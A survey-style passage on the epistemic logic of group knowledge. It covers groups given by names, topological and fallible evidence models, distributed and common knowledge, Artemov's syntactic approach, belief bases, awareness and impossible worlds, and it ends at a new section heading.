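So far we have treated a group as a fixed list of members. As Bílková and Sedlár (2023) point out in *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, this makes the group's membership common knowledge. Yet we often talk about groups such as "bot accounts" or "democrats" without knowing who is in them. Adam Grove and Halpern therefore replaced lists of agents with names that may apply to different people in different worlds. For each name n, Eₙ means "everyone named n knows" and Sₙ means "someone named n knows".

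*Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy 2021) illustrates this with Trump supporters and trolls. In one world there are two supporters and no trolls, and only one of the supporters knows that Trump was impeached. Since there are no trolls, it is trivially true that every troll knows he was impeached, and also that every troll knows he was not. In another world, some troll knows that Trump lost the election, but no troll knows that some troll knows this. Every agent in the model has a partition, so the troll who knows about the election also knows that he knows. He must therefore not know that he is a troll.

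"Someone named n knows" is a monotone operator that is not closed under finite conjunction, because one person named n may know p and another q without either knowing both. It fits naturally into a neighbourhood model. For each world, Bílková and colleagues list the sets of worlds that the people with that name consider possible. Someone named n knows φ if φ is true throughout at least one set on the list, and everyone named n knows φ if φ is true throughout every set on the list. They use this semantics to show that Grove and Halpern's axioms do not depend on partitions, even though the original models used them.

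They also add common and distributed knowledge, with complete axioms for each. To define common knowledge, we follow chains of accessible worlds as usual, but at each world we count only the people who have the name there. Suppose that whoever is in an office building always hears and recognizes an announcement over its loudspeakers. The event that the announcement is being made is then belief-closed for "the people in the building", so they have common knowledge of it even if none of them knows who else is inside.

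When members are unsure who belongs to a group, the group can have distributed knowledge of p without having distributed knowledge that it does, even if every member has full introspection. Suppose Ann is on a committee, and neither she nor Bob knows whether Bob is on it too. Bob knows p and Ann does not. If Bob is in fact a member, the committee has distributed knowledge of p. But even if Ann and Bob pooled everything they know, they could not rule out a world where Bob is not a member. In that world the committee consists only of Ann, who does not know p, so the committee does not have distributed knowledge of p there.

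## Knowledge based on evidence: topological models

A list of known events records what an agent knows but not how she knows it. Topological models derive her knowledge from her evidence. Suppose Ann is measuring a length x. Her instrument is never exact, so each measurement shows only that x lies strictly between two numbers, but she can make those numbers as close together as she likes. If x is 3, she can find out that it is between 2.9 and 3.1, or between 2.99 and 3.01, but no measurement shows that it is exactly 3.

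The events that such evidence can establish form a *topology*. This is a family of events that includes the impossible event and the event containing every state, and that meets two conditions:

- Finite intersection: if two events are in the family, so is the event that both are true. Ann can combine two measurements, or any finite number.
- Arbitrary union: given any events in the family, even infinitely many, the event that at least one of them is true is also in the family. Evidence for any one of them is evidence for this weaker claim.

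We call the events in the family *open*. An intersection of infinitely many open events need not be open, because an observer usually can't make infinitely many observations and combine them (Sedlár 2026, *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*). For example, "x is exactly 3" is the intersection of infinitely many open intervals but is not open.

### Knowledge as true evidence

On the simplest account, an agent knows e when she has true evidence that entails e:

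K(e) = {s : some open U contains s and U ⊆ e}.

K(e) is the largest open event inside e, which topologists call the interior of e. Knowledge in this sense is true and monotone, and an agent who knows two events knows their conjunction. It also has positive introspection, because if evidence U entails e, the agent knows e at every state in U, so U also entails that she knows e.

Negative introspection can fail. Suppose x is exactly 3, and let e be the event that x is greater than 3. Ann does not know e, because e is false. But every measurement leaves open values slightly above 3, and at those values she could find out that e is true. So she does not know that she does not know e.

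McKinsey and Tarski studied this semantics in the 1940s, before possible-worlds models existed. As Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek explain in *Structures for Epistemic Logic*, possible-worlds models with a reflexive and transitive relation are the special case in which infinite intersections of open events are also open. Each state then has a smallest open event containing it, which consists of exactly the states accessible from it. Partitions are the narrower case in which the complement of every open event is also open.

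### Common knowledge as shared evidence

Suppose each agent has her own topology. An event is open for an agent exactly when she knows it whenever it is true, so the belief-closed events are those that are open for everyone. An event e is therefore common knowledge at s, in the fixed-point sense, if some event that is open for everyone contains s and entails e. Van Benthem and Sarenac, in *The Geometry of Knowledge*, describe this as the knowledge of an additional agent, whose topology is the intersection of the original agents' topologies.

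Every finite level of "everyone knows" can hold without common knowledge in this sense, as in the limit-state example, where Ann's and Bob's knowledge is topological. Van Benthem and Sarenac construct another example in a more familiar space, the plane of points (x, y) with rational coordinates. Each agent knows one coordinate exactly (agent 1 knows y and agent 2 knows x) and can measure the other as precisely as she likes.

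A row of ever smaller squares lies along the horizontal axis, approaching the origin from the right. A fact p is true everywhere outside the squares. At every point on the axis inside the nth square, n levels of knowledge of p hold. But at some such point agent 2 does not know that these n levels hold, because they fail at points arbitrarily close above or below it.

At the origin, every finite level holds. For any n, agent 1 can measure x precisely enough to rule out all the squares before the nth, and in the remaining squares at least n levels hold along the axis. But no measurement rules out all the squares, and each square contains a point on the axis where some level fails. Agent 1 therefore doesn't know that all the levels hold, so p is not common knowledge in the fixed-point sense.

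Sentences of the usual language cannot reveal this difference. Van Benthem and Sarenac prove that the usual axioms for fixed-point common knowledge among agents with positive but not negative introspection are complete for topological models, and even for the rational plane alone. They left open the logic of the iterated version.

They also look for a counterpart to Barwise's shared situations. Using the evidence that all members have in common gives the fixed point again, so they suggest a stricter notion, on which a group's evidence may fix both coordinates only approximately. For example, the event that x and y are different or both 0 is open for each agent, so it is common knowledge at the origin. But someone who could measure both coordinates only approximately would not know it there, because x and y might be equal and slightly above 0. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek use a cross-shaped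 event to make the same point. The stricter notion requires states to be pairs of coordinates, so it is doubtful as a general account of shared situations.

### Evidence that arrives over time

*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) applies topology to people who learn inductively and can change their minds only a limited number of times. Suppose Bob keeps checking whether Alice's account holds enough collateral, and wants to know whether, from some time on, it always will. No method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer eventually. But with at most five changes of mind, Bob can settle the more specific claim that the account falls short at most twice and is sufficient from then on. If this claim is true, he can reach a stable, justified belief in it, and therefore in what it entails. Namachivayam says that Bob then has a true reason to believe the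 conclusion.

Namachivayam considers Lewis's definition of common knowledge too strict because it derives every level from a single state of affairs, while people may have different reasons for different levels. But the finite levels alone are not enough, because someone with a separate reason for each level may be unable to combine those reasons. Namachivayam therefore defines common inductive knowledge of p as the weakest proposition that entails p and that everyone has a true reason to believe whenever it is true.

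The application is an inductive version of coordinated attack. Several laboratories must converge on the same verdict on a hypothesis without communicating, and must never settle on a false positive. Success depends on the fixed point, as it does for Gray's generals.

### Finite models and decidability

In *Common Knowledge Always, Forever*, Diéguez and Fernández-Duque (2026) place common knowledge in a larger family of notions of group knowledge. They borrow the operations "first a, then b", "a or b", and "any number of times" from propositional dynamic logic, a logic of computer programs. Common knowledge between Ann and Bob corresponds to "Ann or Bob, any number of times", and other combinations give other notions.

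When knowledge is interpreted as topological interior, every sentence that has a model has a finite one, of a size we can bound in advance. An algorithm can therefore decide which sentences are valid. In the proof, knowing that one knows something is equivalent to knowing it, so we can replace each agent by "this agent, any number of times" and apply known results about programs.

But if we ignore the actual world when evaluating knowledge, "Ann knows φ" requires only that φ be true at every *other* world her evidence leaves open. Sentences can then fix how many worlds a cell contains, even when each agent's evidence partitions the worlds. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob each leave open at least one other world, and that any other world they leave open differs from the actual one about a fact w. Each cell must then contain exactly two worlds, since among any three worlds two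 would agree about w.

Moving to the other world in Ann's cell and then to the other world in Bob's now acts as one step forward in time. A sentence can state that q is true after some number of these steps but is not true now and was not true at any earlier step. In a finite model, the steps eventually lead back to the starting world, so every later stage is also an earlier one and the sentence cannot be true. It can be true in an infinite model whose worlds form an endless line.

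Diéguez and Fernández-Duque prove that the logic, despite lacking finite models, is decidable when the variant has positive introspection. They conjecture that it is decidable in general, and leave open whether it remains decidable when the language also includes distributed knowledge.

### Knowledge from undefeated evidence

People often lose confidence when they meet opposing evidence, even if it is misleading. A definition of knowledge that only requires some true evidence doesn't reflect this, because an agent's false evidence makes no difference to what she knows. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit 2018) allows an agent's evidence to be false and inconsistent. She forms the largest possible bodies of evidence in which any finite number of pieces are consistent with each other, and believes what follows from every such body.

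Infinite bodies of evidence cause a problem for this definition. Suppose her evidence is that x lies strictly between 0 and 1, between 0 and 1/2, between 0 and 1/3, and so on. Any finite number of these claims can be true together, but they can't all be true, so she believes everything, including contradictions.

Topological evidence models avoid this. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, give each agent two kinds of evidence:

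- Her *hard evidence* is the cell of her partition that contains the actual state, and it is always true.
- Her *soft evidence* consists of the nonempty open events inside that cell. It may be false, and two pieces may contradict each other.

A piece of evidence is *undefeated* if it is consistent with every other piece the agent has, meaning that it overlaps every nonempty open event inside her cell (in topological terms, it is dense in the cell). She believes e if some undefeated evidence entails e, and she knows e if some true, undefeated evidence entails e. In the example with infinitely many intervals, for every n she believes that x is less than 1/n, but she does not believe a contradiction.

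□e is the interior of e, and ◇e is ¬□¬e. An agent believes e when her hard evidence entails ◇□e, and she knows e when she believes it and □e is true. Sedlár shows that when all evidence lies in a single cell, the same formulas work in intuitionistic logic, and that relevant logic needs one extra operator.

This knowledge is fallible because new evidence can defeat it. It satisfies positive introspection but not negative introspection. An agent who believes e also believes that she knows e, so she cannot tell which of her beliefs are knowledge.

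### Pooling everyone's evidence

To pool a group's evidence, we intersect the members' cells and take the *join topology*, the smallest topology that includes every member's topology. Its open events are the unions of events of the form

U₁ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ,

with one open event from each member. In the rational plane, agent 1 contributes the exact value of y and agent 2 the exact value of x, so every event is open in the join topology and together they can identify the point.

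If knowledge is true evidence, a group with the join topology knows whatever follows from the events that its members know. A new member can only add to this knowledge. The result is different if we apply the definition of fallible knowledge to the pooled evidence.

Suppose a train leaves at noon. Ann has read the current timetable, while Bob has an old one that gives one o'clock. There are two worlds, *noon* and *one*, and neither person has hard evidence that excludes either. Ann's evidence {noon} is true and none of her other evidence conflicts with it, so she knows when the train leaves. The pooled evidence contains both {noon} and {one}, and each defeats the other. The only undefeated evidence is the event containing both worlds, so Ann and Bob as a group do not know when the train leaves. Group monotonicity therefore fails, since Ann knows something that the group does not.

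A group can even fail to believe something that all its members know. In an example from Baltag and colleagues, Charles is on trial after the murder of his wife Daisy. Killing her and intending to kill her are both crimes, so he is innocent only in world 3.

| World | Did Charles kill her? | Did he intend to? | Is he guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 (actual) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
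| 3 | No | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Alice, the jury foreperson, has heard a colleague of Charles's testify that Charles asked about collecting life insurance after a sudden death. This is true evidence of intent, {2,4}. She has also heard a friend give Charles a false alibi, {3,4}. Bob, the detective, has a drunken witness's true statement that Charles killed Daisy, {1,2}, and forged love letters that suggest Charles did not intend to kill her, {1,3}. The court has not admitted Bob's evidence, and Bob has not seen Alice's.

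Alice's two pieces of evidence are consistent, since both are true in world 4. Her evidence of intent is therefore undefeated, and because it is also true, she knows that Charles is guilty. Bob knows it too, because the witness's statement is true and consistent with the letters. But the false alibi and the forged letters are both true in world 3, so the pooled evidence includes {3}, which conflicts with any event that entails guilt. If Alice and Bob shared all their evidence, they would have reasonable doubt.

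### Is this still distributed knowledge?

Aldo Ramírez, Saúl Fernández and Aybüke Özgün objected to this definition because it violates group monotonicity. Fernández proposed pooling only evidence that is undefeated for the member who has it. On his definition, the group knows e if its members know events that jointly entail e. Ann and Bob then have distributed knowledge that the train leaves at noon. Alice and Bob have distributed knowledge that Charles is guilty and also that world 2 is actual, because {2,4} and {1,2} have only world 2 in common.

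Baltag and colleagues reply that the members could not reach this knowledge by talking. Alice knows that Charles intended to kill Daisy, but she also believes the false alibi and can't tell which of the two is knowledge. So she can share all her beliefs or all her evidence, but not only what she knows. Sharing beliefs would not help here, because Alice believes that Charles intended to kill Daisy but did not, while Bob believes that he killed her without intending to.

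They model communication as an event in which every member of the group receives all the others' hard and soft evidence. Afterwards, each member knows exactly what the group knew beforehand under the join topology. They conclude that the failure of monotonicity is "a feature, not a bug", since any realistic account must let new evidence defeat fallible knowledge.

This result follows almost immediately from the definition of sharing, which gives every member the pooled evidence. Its importance therefore depends on whether people would treat that evidence as the model does. The model has no degrees of reliability, so a forged letter can defeat support as thoroughly as a fingerprint. Alice and Bob might do better to ask who wrote the letters. Still, the reply answers the objection that a group should always keep its members' knowledge, because even careful people can come to doubt something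 true after hearing misleading evidence.

### What replaces group monotonicity

Baltag and colleagues give three weaker principles. Here A is the group of all agents, i is one of them, and B stands for belief.

| Principle | Axiom |
|---|---|
| The group knows what each member believes | Bᵢφ → K_A Bᵢφ |
| The group keeps a member's knowledge if it still believes it | (Kᵢφ ∧ B_Aφ) → K_Aφ |
| The group never believes that something its members know is false | (K₁φ₁ ∧ … ∧ Kₙφₙ) → ¬B_A¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) |

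The axiom about members' beliefs holds because an agent's beliefs are the same throughout her cell, so she has hard evidence of what she believes. The axiom about keeping knowledge holds because the union of the member's true evidence for φ and the group's undefeated evidence for φ entails φ. This union is true because the member's evidence is true, and it is undefeated because the group's evidence is undefeated.

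The last axiom limits the effect of misleading evidence. If each member has true evidence for what she knows, the actual state lies in every one of these pieces of evidence, so their intersection is a nonempty part of the pooled evidence. Any evidence for the opposite conclusion conflicts with this intersection and is therefore defeated. Pooling their evidence may leave Alice and Bob undecided about Charles, but it cannot lead them to believe that he is innocent.

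Together with the usual axioms for knowledge and belief, which hold for the group as well as for individuals, these principles form a complete and decidable logic for individuals and the group of all agents. Adding an operator for what is true after everyone shares their evidence doesn't let the language express anything new. Baltag and colleagues also give a complete and decidable logic of hard and soft evidence for all subgroups. Knowledge and belief can be defined in that logic, so the logic of knowledge and belief for arbitrary subgroups is decidable too, but nobody has yet found a complete set of axioms for it.

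### Why the tests conflict

Two natural requirements on distributed knowledge conflict in these models. The first is that a group knows whatever any of its members knows, and the second is that the members can learn what the group knows by sharing their evidence. The join-topology definition of fallible group knowledge meets only the second, and Fernández's definition meets only the first. Both agree with the standard definition when each agent's only evidence is her partition cell.

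The conflict cannot arise in a partition model, because each agent's evidence is the single cell that contains the actual world. The agents' cells therefore overlap, no one's evidence can defeat anyone else's, and pooling only rules out more worlds. Each agent can also tell what she knows from what she does not, so she can share exactly what she knows.

The conflict arises only when knowledge must be undefeated as well as based on true evidence, and some of the evidence is false, so topology alone does not cause it. If knowledge is merely true evidence, the group loses no knowledge when someone joins, and sharing evidence gives every member the knowledge the group had. For undefeated knowledge, the join topology is the better guide to what the members could come to know together. Fernández's definition instead describes what an outsider could work out if told exactly which of the members'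 beliefs were knowledge.

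## Knowledge described by sentences: scenarios, belief bases and awareness

Neighbourhood and topological models represent what people know as events, so they cannot describe someone who knows that 1 + 1 = 2 but can't factor a large number. We have to start from sentences to describe such a person. The logician Sergei Artemov also starts from sentences because, he argues, a possible-worlds model nearly always contains more information than the story it is supposed to represent.

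### One model settles too much

Suppose a coin lands heads up, and Alice sees it but Bob does not. Epistemic logicians usually model this with two worlds, heads and tails, which Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. Artemov (2022) points out in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* that several statements true in this model do not follow from the story. One is that Bob knows that Alice knows how the coin landed.

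This happens because whatever is true at every world of a model is common knowledge in it. In both worlds, Alice knows how the coin landed, so it is common knowledge that she does. We could add worlds where Alice has her eyes shut. But if Bob considers those worlds possible, he does not know whether she looked, and that doesn't follow from the story either.

Artemov calls a model *exact* for a description if the sentences true at the model's actual world are precisely those that follow from the description. He proves that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete, meaning that for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation follows from the description.

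- If there is an exact model, every sentence is either true or false at its actual world, so the description is complete.
- If the description is complete, the sentences that follow from it form a maximal consistent set, one to which we cannot add any sentence without contradiction. Logicians use all such sets as the worlds of a very large model, the canonical model. In that model, the world that corresponds to the description makes exactly those sentences true.

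Few descriptions are complete. "Both agents know m" is incomplete because it leaves open whether agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows m. But "m is common knowledge" is complete if m is the only basic sentence in the language. Artemov writes this description as the infinite set m, Em, E²m, … and proves by induction that it is complete. If a sentence X follows from the set, so does "agent 1 knows X", because the set implies that agent 1 knows each of its members. If the negation of X follows, so does "agent 1 does not know X", because nobody knows a falsehood.

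The muddy children puzzle is also complete once we say which children are muddy and make it common knowledge that each child sees the others' foreheads but does not know whether she is muddy herself, so the usual model is justified. In Artemov's variant, the father announces exactly how many children are muddy, and the story does not specify what the children knew about themselves beforehand. This variant has no exact model, but it is easier to solve. If the father says that k children are muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads knows that she is clean, and one who sees k − 1 knows that she is muddy. Everyone can follow this reasoning, so it becomes common knowledge that all the children know whether they are muddy.

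Artemov therefore proposes to specify a situation by a set of sentences and conclude only what is true in all their models. He applies this to a short game where Alice and Bob take turns to end it or let it continue, with Alice moving first and third. Both are rational, and each is cautious enough to end the game unless they know that the other would let it continue. We assume nothing about what they know of each other's rationality. At the third move, Alice would end the game. Bob cannot know that she would let it continue, since that is false, so he would end it at the second move. For the same reason, Alice ends it at the first.

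A set of sentences can also be much smaller than a model. When four people play poker, there are more than 10²⁴ possible combinations of hands, but the players can reason from a short list of rules. This proposal does not change common knowledge, because we still evaluate the sentences in ordinary possible-worlds models.

### Fully explanatory models

In an earlier paper, *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) starts with worlds that are maximal consistent sets of sentences, including sentences about knowledge, and defines accessibility from them. World x is accessible from w if everything the agent knows at w is true at x. A sentence may be true at every world accessible from w without the agent knowing it at w. Artemov calls a collection of worlds *fully explanatory* if this never happens. The fully explanatory collections are exactly the possible-worlds models.

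The simplest exception has a single world where p is true and the agent does not know p. This world is accessible from itself, so p is true at every accessible world, yet she doesn't know it. With one fully introspective agent and one basic sentence, there are four possible worlds:

- A: she knows that p is true.
- B: p is true but she does not know it.
- C: p is false but she does not know it.
- D: she knows that p is false.

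These worlds form fifteen nonempty collections. Only seven are fully explanatory, those that contain both B and C or neither.

Artemov interprets the condition as a form of common knowledge of the model, since an agent who knew the model could see that p is true at all her accessible worlds and conclude that p. In his main example, Bob tosses a coin for stakes that Ann cannot afford, and the size of the stakes has never occurred to her. She considers two worlds possible, one with heads and one with tails. The stakes are high in both, but she doesn't know that they are. A possible-worlds model would need extra worlds with low stakes to represent her ignorance, and would then describe someone who wonders about the stakes. Artemov builds that larger model and then deletes the extra worlds, but keeps every sentence about Ann's knowledge unchanged.

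This description of Ann is incomplete because the remaining worlds still obey the axioms of S5. By negative introspection, Ann knows that she does not know that the stakes are high. Someone who had never thought of the stakes could not know this.

### What it means to know the model

Aumann did not consider common knowledge of the model an extra assumption. In *Agreeing to disagree*, he argued that a full description of a state includes how each person gets information, so both people know each other's partitions. In a later passage that Fukuda quotes, he wrote that "the model itself must be assumed common knowledge", because otherwise the analysis would be incoherent.

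Fukuda's condition, that everyone can always tell what each person believes, is much stronger. In models of knowledge, the agents meet it only if they all know exactly the same events. Suppose agent 1 knows e. Under the condition, agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows e. Since only true events can be known, "agent 1 knows e" entails e, so by monotonicity agent 2 also knows e. By the same argument, agent 1 knows every event that agent 2 knows.

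If beliefs can be false, two players can sometimes believe different things even though each can always tell what the other believes. One of Fukuda's examples has three states, and both players can identify state 1. At states 2 and 3, player 1 is convinced that the state is 2, while player 2 considers both 2 and 3 possible.

Possible-worlds models assume only that everyone knows what each agent *would* know at each state. They do not require the players to meet Fukuda's condition. In the nine-state example, it is common knowledge that if the state is 5, agent 1's cell is {4,5,6}. Aumann can defend this assumption because, if someone is unsure how another person gets information, we can add states to describe the possibilities. But adding states does not solve Artemov's problem of incomplete descriptions, because even in the largest model every sentence is either true or false at the actual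 world. Aumann later recognized a gap between how we describe games and how we model them, and Artemov credits him with the name "syntactic epistemic logic".

### Belief bases

We can also use sentences to describe each agent's mind instead of the whole situation. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) gives each agent a *belief base*, a stored set of sentences about the world and about what other agents have stored. A state consists of everyone's belief base and a list of the basic facts that are true. We then compute which states are accessible to an agent, namely those where every sentence in her present base is true. The model also has a *context*, the set of states compatible with what the agents take for granted together.

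An agent *explicitly* believes the sentences in her base. She *implicitly* believes whatever is true at every accessible state in the context. Suppose p implies q at every state in the context. Suppose also that agent 1's base contains p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p", while agent 2's base contains only p. Then both agents implicitly believe q, and agent 1 implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, although neither base contains q.

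Implicit belief is closed under logical consequence, but explicit belief need not be, since someone can store "p and q" without storing p. Neither kind of belief is automatically introspective. Agent 2 considers every state in the context possible if p is true in that state, including some states where her own base is empty, so she doesn't implicitly believe that she believes p.

### Explicit and implicit distributed belief

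*A Logic of Explicit and Implicit Distributed Belief* extends this approach to groups by combining the members' belief bases into one. The group explicitly believes the sentences in the combined base and implicitly believes what follows from them.

Suppose Ann has stored only p and Bob has stored only "if p then q", and that the context allows every combination of truth values for p and q. Ann leaves open a state where p is true and q is false, and Bob leaves open a state where both are false, so neither implicitly believes q. Their combined base contains both sentences, which are true together only where q is true. So q is an implicit distributed belief, but not an explicit one, because neither of them has stored it.

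Implicit distributed belief is still the standard notion, which intersects the members' accessible states, because a state makes the whole combined base true exactly when it is accessible to every member. Unlike in the box of coins, the members can always put their information into words, because an agent rules out a state in the context only if one of her stored sentences is false there. Explicit distributed belief is much weaker. It requires only that some member has stored the sentence, and it includes nothing that the members could discover by combining what they believe.

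### Explicit common belief

Lorini and Rapion (2022), in *Logical Theories of Collective Attitudes and the Belief Base Perspective*, define two kinds of common belief. Implicit common belief is the usual iterated notion, applied to implicit belief. For explicit common belief, they add a symbol ▽ to the language of the formulas that agents can store. The formula ▽α is true when everyone has stored both α and ▽α.

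We can check whether ▽α is true by looking for α and ▽α in each base, even though the definition looks circular. ▽α also implies the whole implicit hierarchy. If everyone has stored α and ▽α, both are true at every accessible state. Everyone has therefore stored them at those states too, which makes them true at every state accessible from there, and so on. ▽α is thus belief-closed for implicit belief.

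Implicit common belief does not entail explicit common belief. Suppose Ann and Bob have both stored q and "if q then p", and the context contains two states where they have these same bases and q is true. p is true in one state and false in the other. Both people leave open only the state where p is true, so p is implicit common belief. But neither has stored p, so it is not explicit common belief.

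Explicit common belief is also easier to reason about. With two or more agents, satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete for the logic with implicit common belief, but in PSPACE for the one with explicit common belief. The logic with explicit common belief is compact, and whatever follows from an infinite set of premises has a finite proof.

In Lorini and Rapion's example, two robots meet in a narrow passage and must both keep right or both keep left. An obedient robot performs an action if it explicitly believes that the action is obligatory and that the other robot is obedient. Suppose the robots have explicit common belief that obedience works this way and that both of them are obedient. If they then publicly learn that keeping right is obligatory, it becomes implicit common belief that both will keep right. Publicly learning α here means that everyone adds α and then ▽α to their belief base.

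A designer can give two robots these sentences, but it is less clear when people have anything like ▽α in mind. Storing ▽α also does not make it true. If Bob was distracted during an announcement, Ann may wrongly store ▽α while Bob stores nothing. The definition describes how finite minds could represent common belief, but not what would justify them in doing so, which Lewis's account tries to explain.

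### When stored beliefs conflict

Suppose Carol, whose belief base contains "not p", joins Ann and Bob. The combined base contains both p and "not p". No state makes both true, so the group implicitly believes every sentence. Pooling knowledge never causes this problem, because whatever people know is true at the actual state.

*Variations on distributed belief (2024)* avoids it by considering maximally consistent subgroups, whose members' beliefs are consistent together but would not be if anyone else in the group joined. There are two here, Ann with Bob and Bob with Carol. A group has *cautious* distributed belief in what every such subgroup distributively believes, and *bold* distributed belief in what at least one does.

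| Sentence | Ann and Bob | Bob and Carol | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | no | no | yes |
| not p | no | yes | no | yes |
| q | yes | no | no | yes |
| if p then q | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Cautious belief violates group monotonicity, since Ann and Bob believe q as a group until Carol joins. Bold belief satisfies it as long as each person's own beliefs are consistent, because each consistent subgroup is part of a maximal one in the larger group. But bold belief isn't closed under conjunction, since the group believes p and believes "not p" without believing their conjunction.

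Leaving out whole people can also lose beliefs that nobody disputes. If Carol has also stored r, the group does not cautiously believe r, because Ann and Bob do not. We can keep r by using maximal consistent sets of *sentences*, since r belongs to all of them. The logic of explicit and implicit distributed belief also has a variant that preserves consistency, which *Variations on distributed belief* describes as another use of maximal consistency.

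Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each stored sentence a weight. A group's weight for a sentence is the sum of the members' weights for it, and a state's implausibility is the total weight of the stored sentences that are false there. The group believes φ to degree k if φ is true at every state in the context whose implausibility is at most k. Equivalently, φ still follows from the base whichever sentences we remove, as long as their total weight is at most k.

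Suppose Ann gives p weight 3, Bob gives "if p then q" weight 2, and Carol gives "not p" weight 1.

| State | Stored sentences that are false | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| p and q true | not p | 1 |
| p true, q false | if p then q; not p | 3 |
| p false, q true | p | 3 |
| p and q false | p | 3 |

The group believes p and q to degree 2, because only the first state has implausibility 2 or less. It believes "not p" only to degree 0. It believes everything to degree 0, even contradictions, because no state has implausibility 0. The grading therefore confines the inconsistency to low degrees without removing it. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure the strength of a group's disagreement by how much weight must be removed before its base becomes consistent, which is 1 here. A group's beliefs are informative only at that degree or higher.

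In one of their examples, the four members of a committee agree that a project deserves funding if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann thinks the idea is innovative and Cath thinks it isn't, while Bob thinks the team is strong and John thinks it isn't. If every belief has weight 1, the disagreement has strength 2, because the committee must give up one opinion about the idea and one about the team.

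These degrees can be misleading. Without Carol, Ann and Bob believe q only to degree 1, because the state where p is true and q is false has implausibility 2. When Carol joins, the group believes q to degree 2, even though she rejects the premise that supports it, because her objection makes both states where p is true less plausible, including the one where q is false. The strength of disagreement also rises from 0 to 1, so the group's degree of belief in q still exceeds it by 1. It is therefore better to compare a degree of belief with the strength of disagreement than to read it alone. Adding the weights also assumes that the members are independent, so a false report counts twice if two members have read it.

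### Awareness

Belief-base approaches start with the beliefs an agent has stored and derive her implicit beliefs from them. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's logic of general awareness, from the 1980s, starts instead with an ordinary possible-worlds model, which determines implicit knowledge, and adds a list of the sentences each agent is aware of at each world. An agent explicitly knows φ if she implicitly knows φ and is aware of φ. Lorini shows how to translate his logic of individual belief into the logic of general awareness. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes as standard the view that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes a different semantics.

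The effect of awareness depends on how we define it. If Ann is aware of every sentence whose terms she has thought about, she can fail to know things about stakes that never occurred to her. But she will still know the prime factors of a large number as soon as she considers them. To avoid this, we have to count her as aware only of sentences whose truth she has worked out, and then the list of those sentences almost entirely determines what she knows.

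The implicit versions of common and distributed knowledge remain as they were, because the worlds and relations have not changed. The explicit versions are harder to define. Suppose a restaurant takes only cash. This is true at every world of the model, so it is implicit common knowledge. Ann and Bob have both thought about it, so both explicitly know it. But Ann leaves open a world where Bob has never thought about how to pay. We can define common explicit knowledge in at least two ways:

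- It is implicit common knowledge of which everyone is aware. On this definition, Ann and Bob have it.
- Everyone explicitly knows it, everyone explicitly knows that everyone explicitly knows it, and so on. On this definition they do not, because Ann does not know that Bob explicitly knows it.

The second definition is closer to the ordinary idea, because Ann cannot rely on Bob to bring cash. But it requires awareness of longer and longer sentences, so nobody who is aware of only finitely many sentences can satisfy it. This problem disappears if anyone who is aware of φ is also aware of every sentence about who knows φ or is aware of it. Common explicit knowledge of φ is then equivalent to implicit common knowledge that φ is true and that everyone is aware of φ.

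There are more possibilities for distributed explicit knowledge, and two cases help to separate them. In the first, Ann explicitly knows p and has never thought about q, while Bob explicitly knows q and has never thought about p. Do they have distributed explicit knowledge of "p and q"? In the second, Ann watched the street all morning, so her information implies that no van passed, but she has never thought about vans. Bob has thought about vans but was not there. Do they have distributed explicit knowledge that no van passed?

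| Definition | "p and q" | "No van passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit distributed knowledge, and every member is aware of it | no | no |
| Implicit distributed knowledge, and some member is aware of it | no | yes |
| Implicit distributed knowledge, and some member is aware of each of its terms | yes | yes |
| It follows from what the members explicitly know, and some member is aware of each of its terms | yes | no |

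The first definition is the least promising because it violates group monotonicity. Under it, a group can lose knowledge when someone joins who has not thought about the subject. The choice between the last two depends on how the members communicate. If they only report what they explicitly know, Bob will not find out about the van. If he can ask, "Did you see a van?", Ann will become aware of the question and answer it. No definition of distributed explicit knowledge is generally accepted, and I see no reason to expect one to suit both kinds of conversation.

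The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use several state spaces instead of lists of sentences, and some of these spaces describe the world in more detail than others. If Ann has never thought about the stakes, the states she considers possible belong to a space that leaves them out. In that space, "the stakes are high" is neither true nor false. So, unlike Artemov's Ann, she doesn't know that she doesn't know that the stakes are high.

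Heifetz, Meier and Schipper keep the iterated definition of common knowledge and define common awareness in the same way. They prove that whenever everyone is aware of an event, they are commonly aware of it. Each person can then consider whether the others are aware of it, but need not know that they are. They later extended Aumann's agreement theorem to such models. To define distributed knowledge, we could translate each member's information into a space detailed enough for everyone's terms and then take the intersection. Ann and Bob would then have distributed knowledge that p and q are both true, but not that no van passed, as under the last definition in the table.

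### Impossible worlds

We can also avoid logical omniscience by letting agents leave open impossible worlds, where we stipulate which sentences are true. Suppose Ann knows p and Bob knows "if p then q", and both leave open an impossible world where these two sentences are true and q is false. On the intersection definition, q is not distributed knowledge, although it follows from what they know, and adding people who also leave that world open would not change this.

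Impossible worlds also affect common knowledge. Suppose φ is true at every reachable world, but one of the worlds that Ann leaves open is impossible, and "everyone knows φ" is false there by stipulation. Then everyone knows φ, but Ann does not know that everyone knows it. So φ is common knowledge if we define it by reachability, but not if we define it by iterating "everyone knows", which already fails at the second level. No definition of common knowledge for models with impossible worlds has become standard.

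*Bounded Multi-agent Reasoning (2020)* argues more generally that definitions of group knowledge inherit the idealizations of possible-worlds models. It studies how distributed knowledge can become actual knowledge among people with limited reasoning ability. Ann and Bob have to communicate, and then one of them must draw the conclusion.

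## Knowledge as having a justification or a proof

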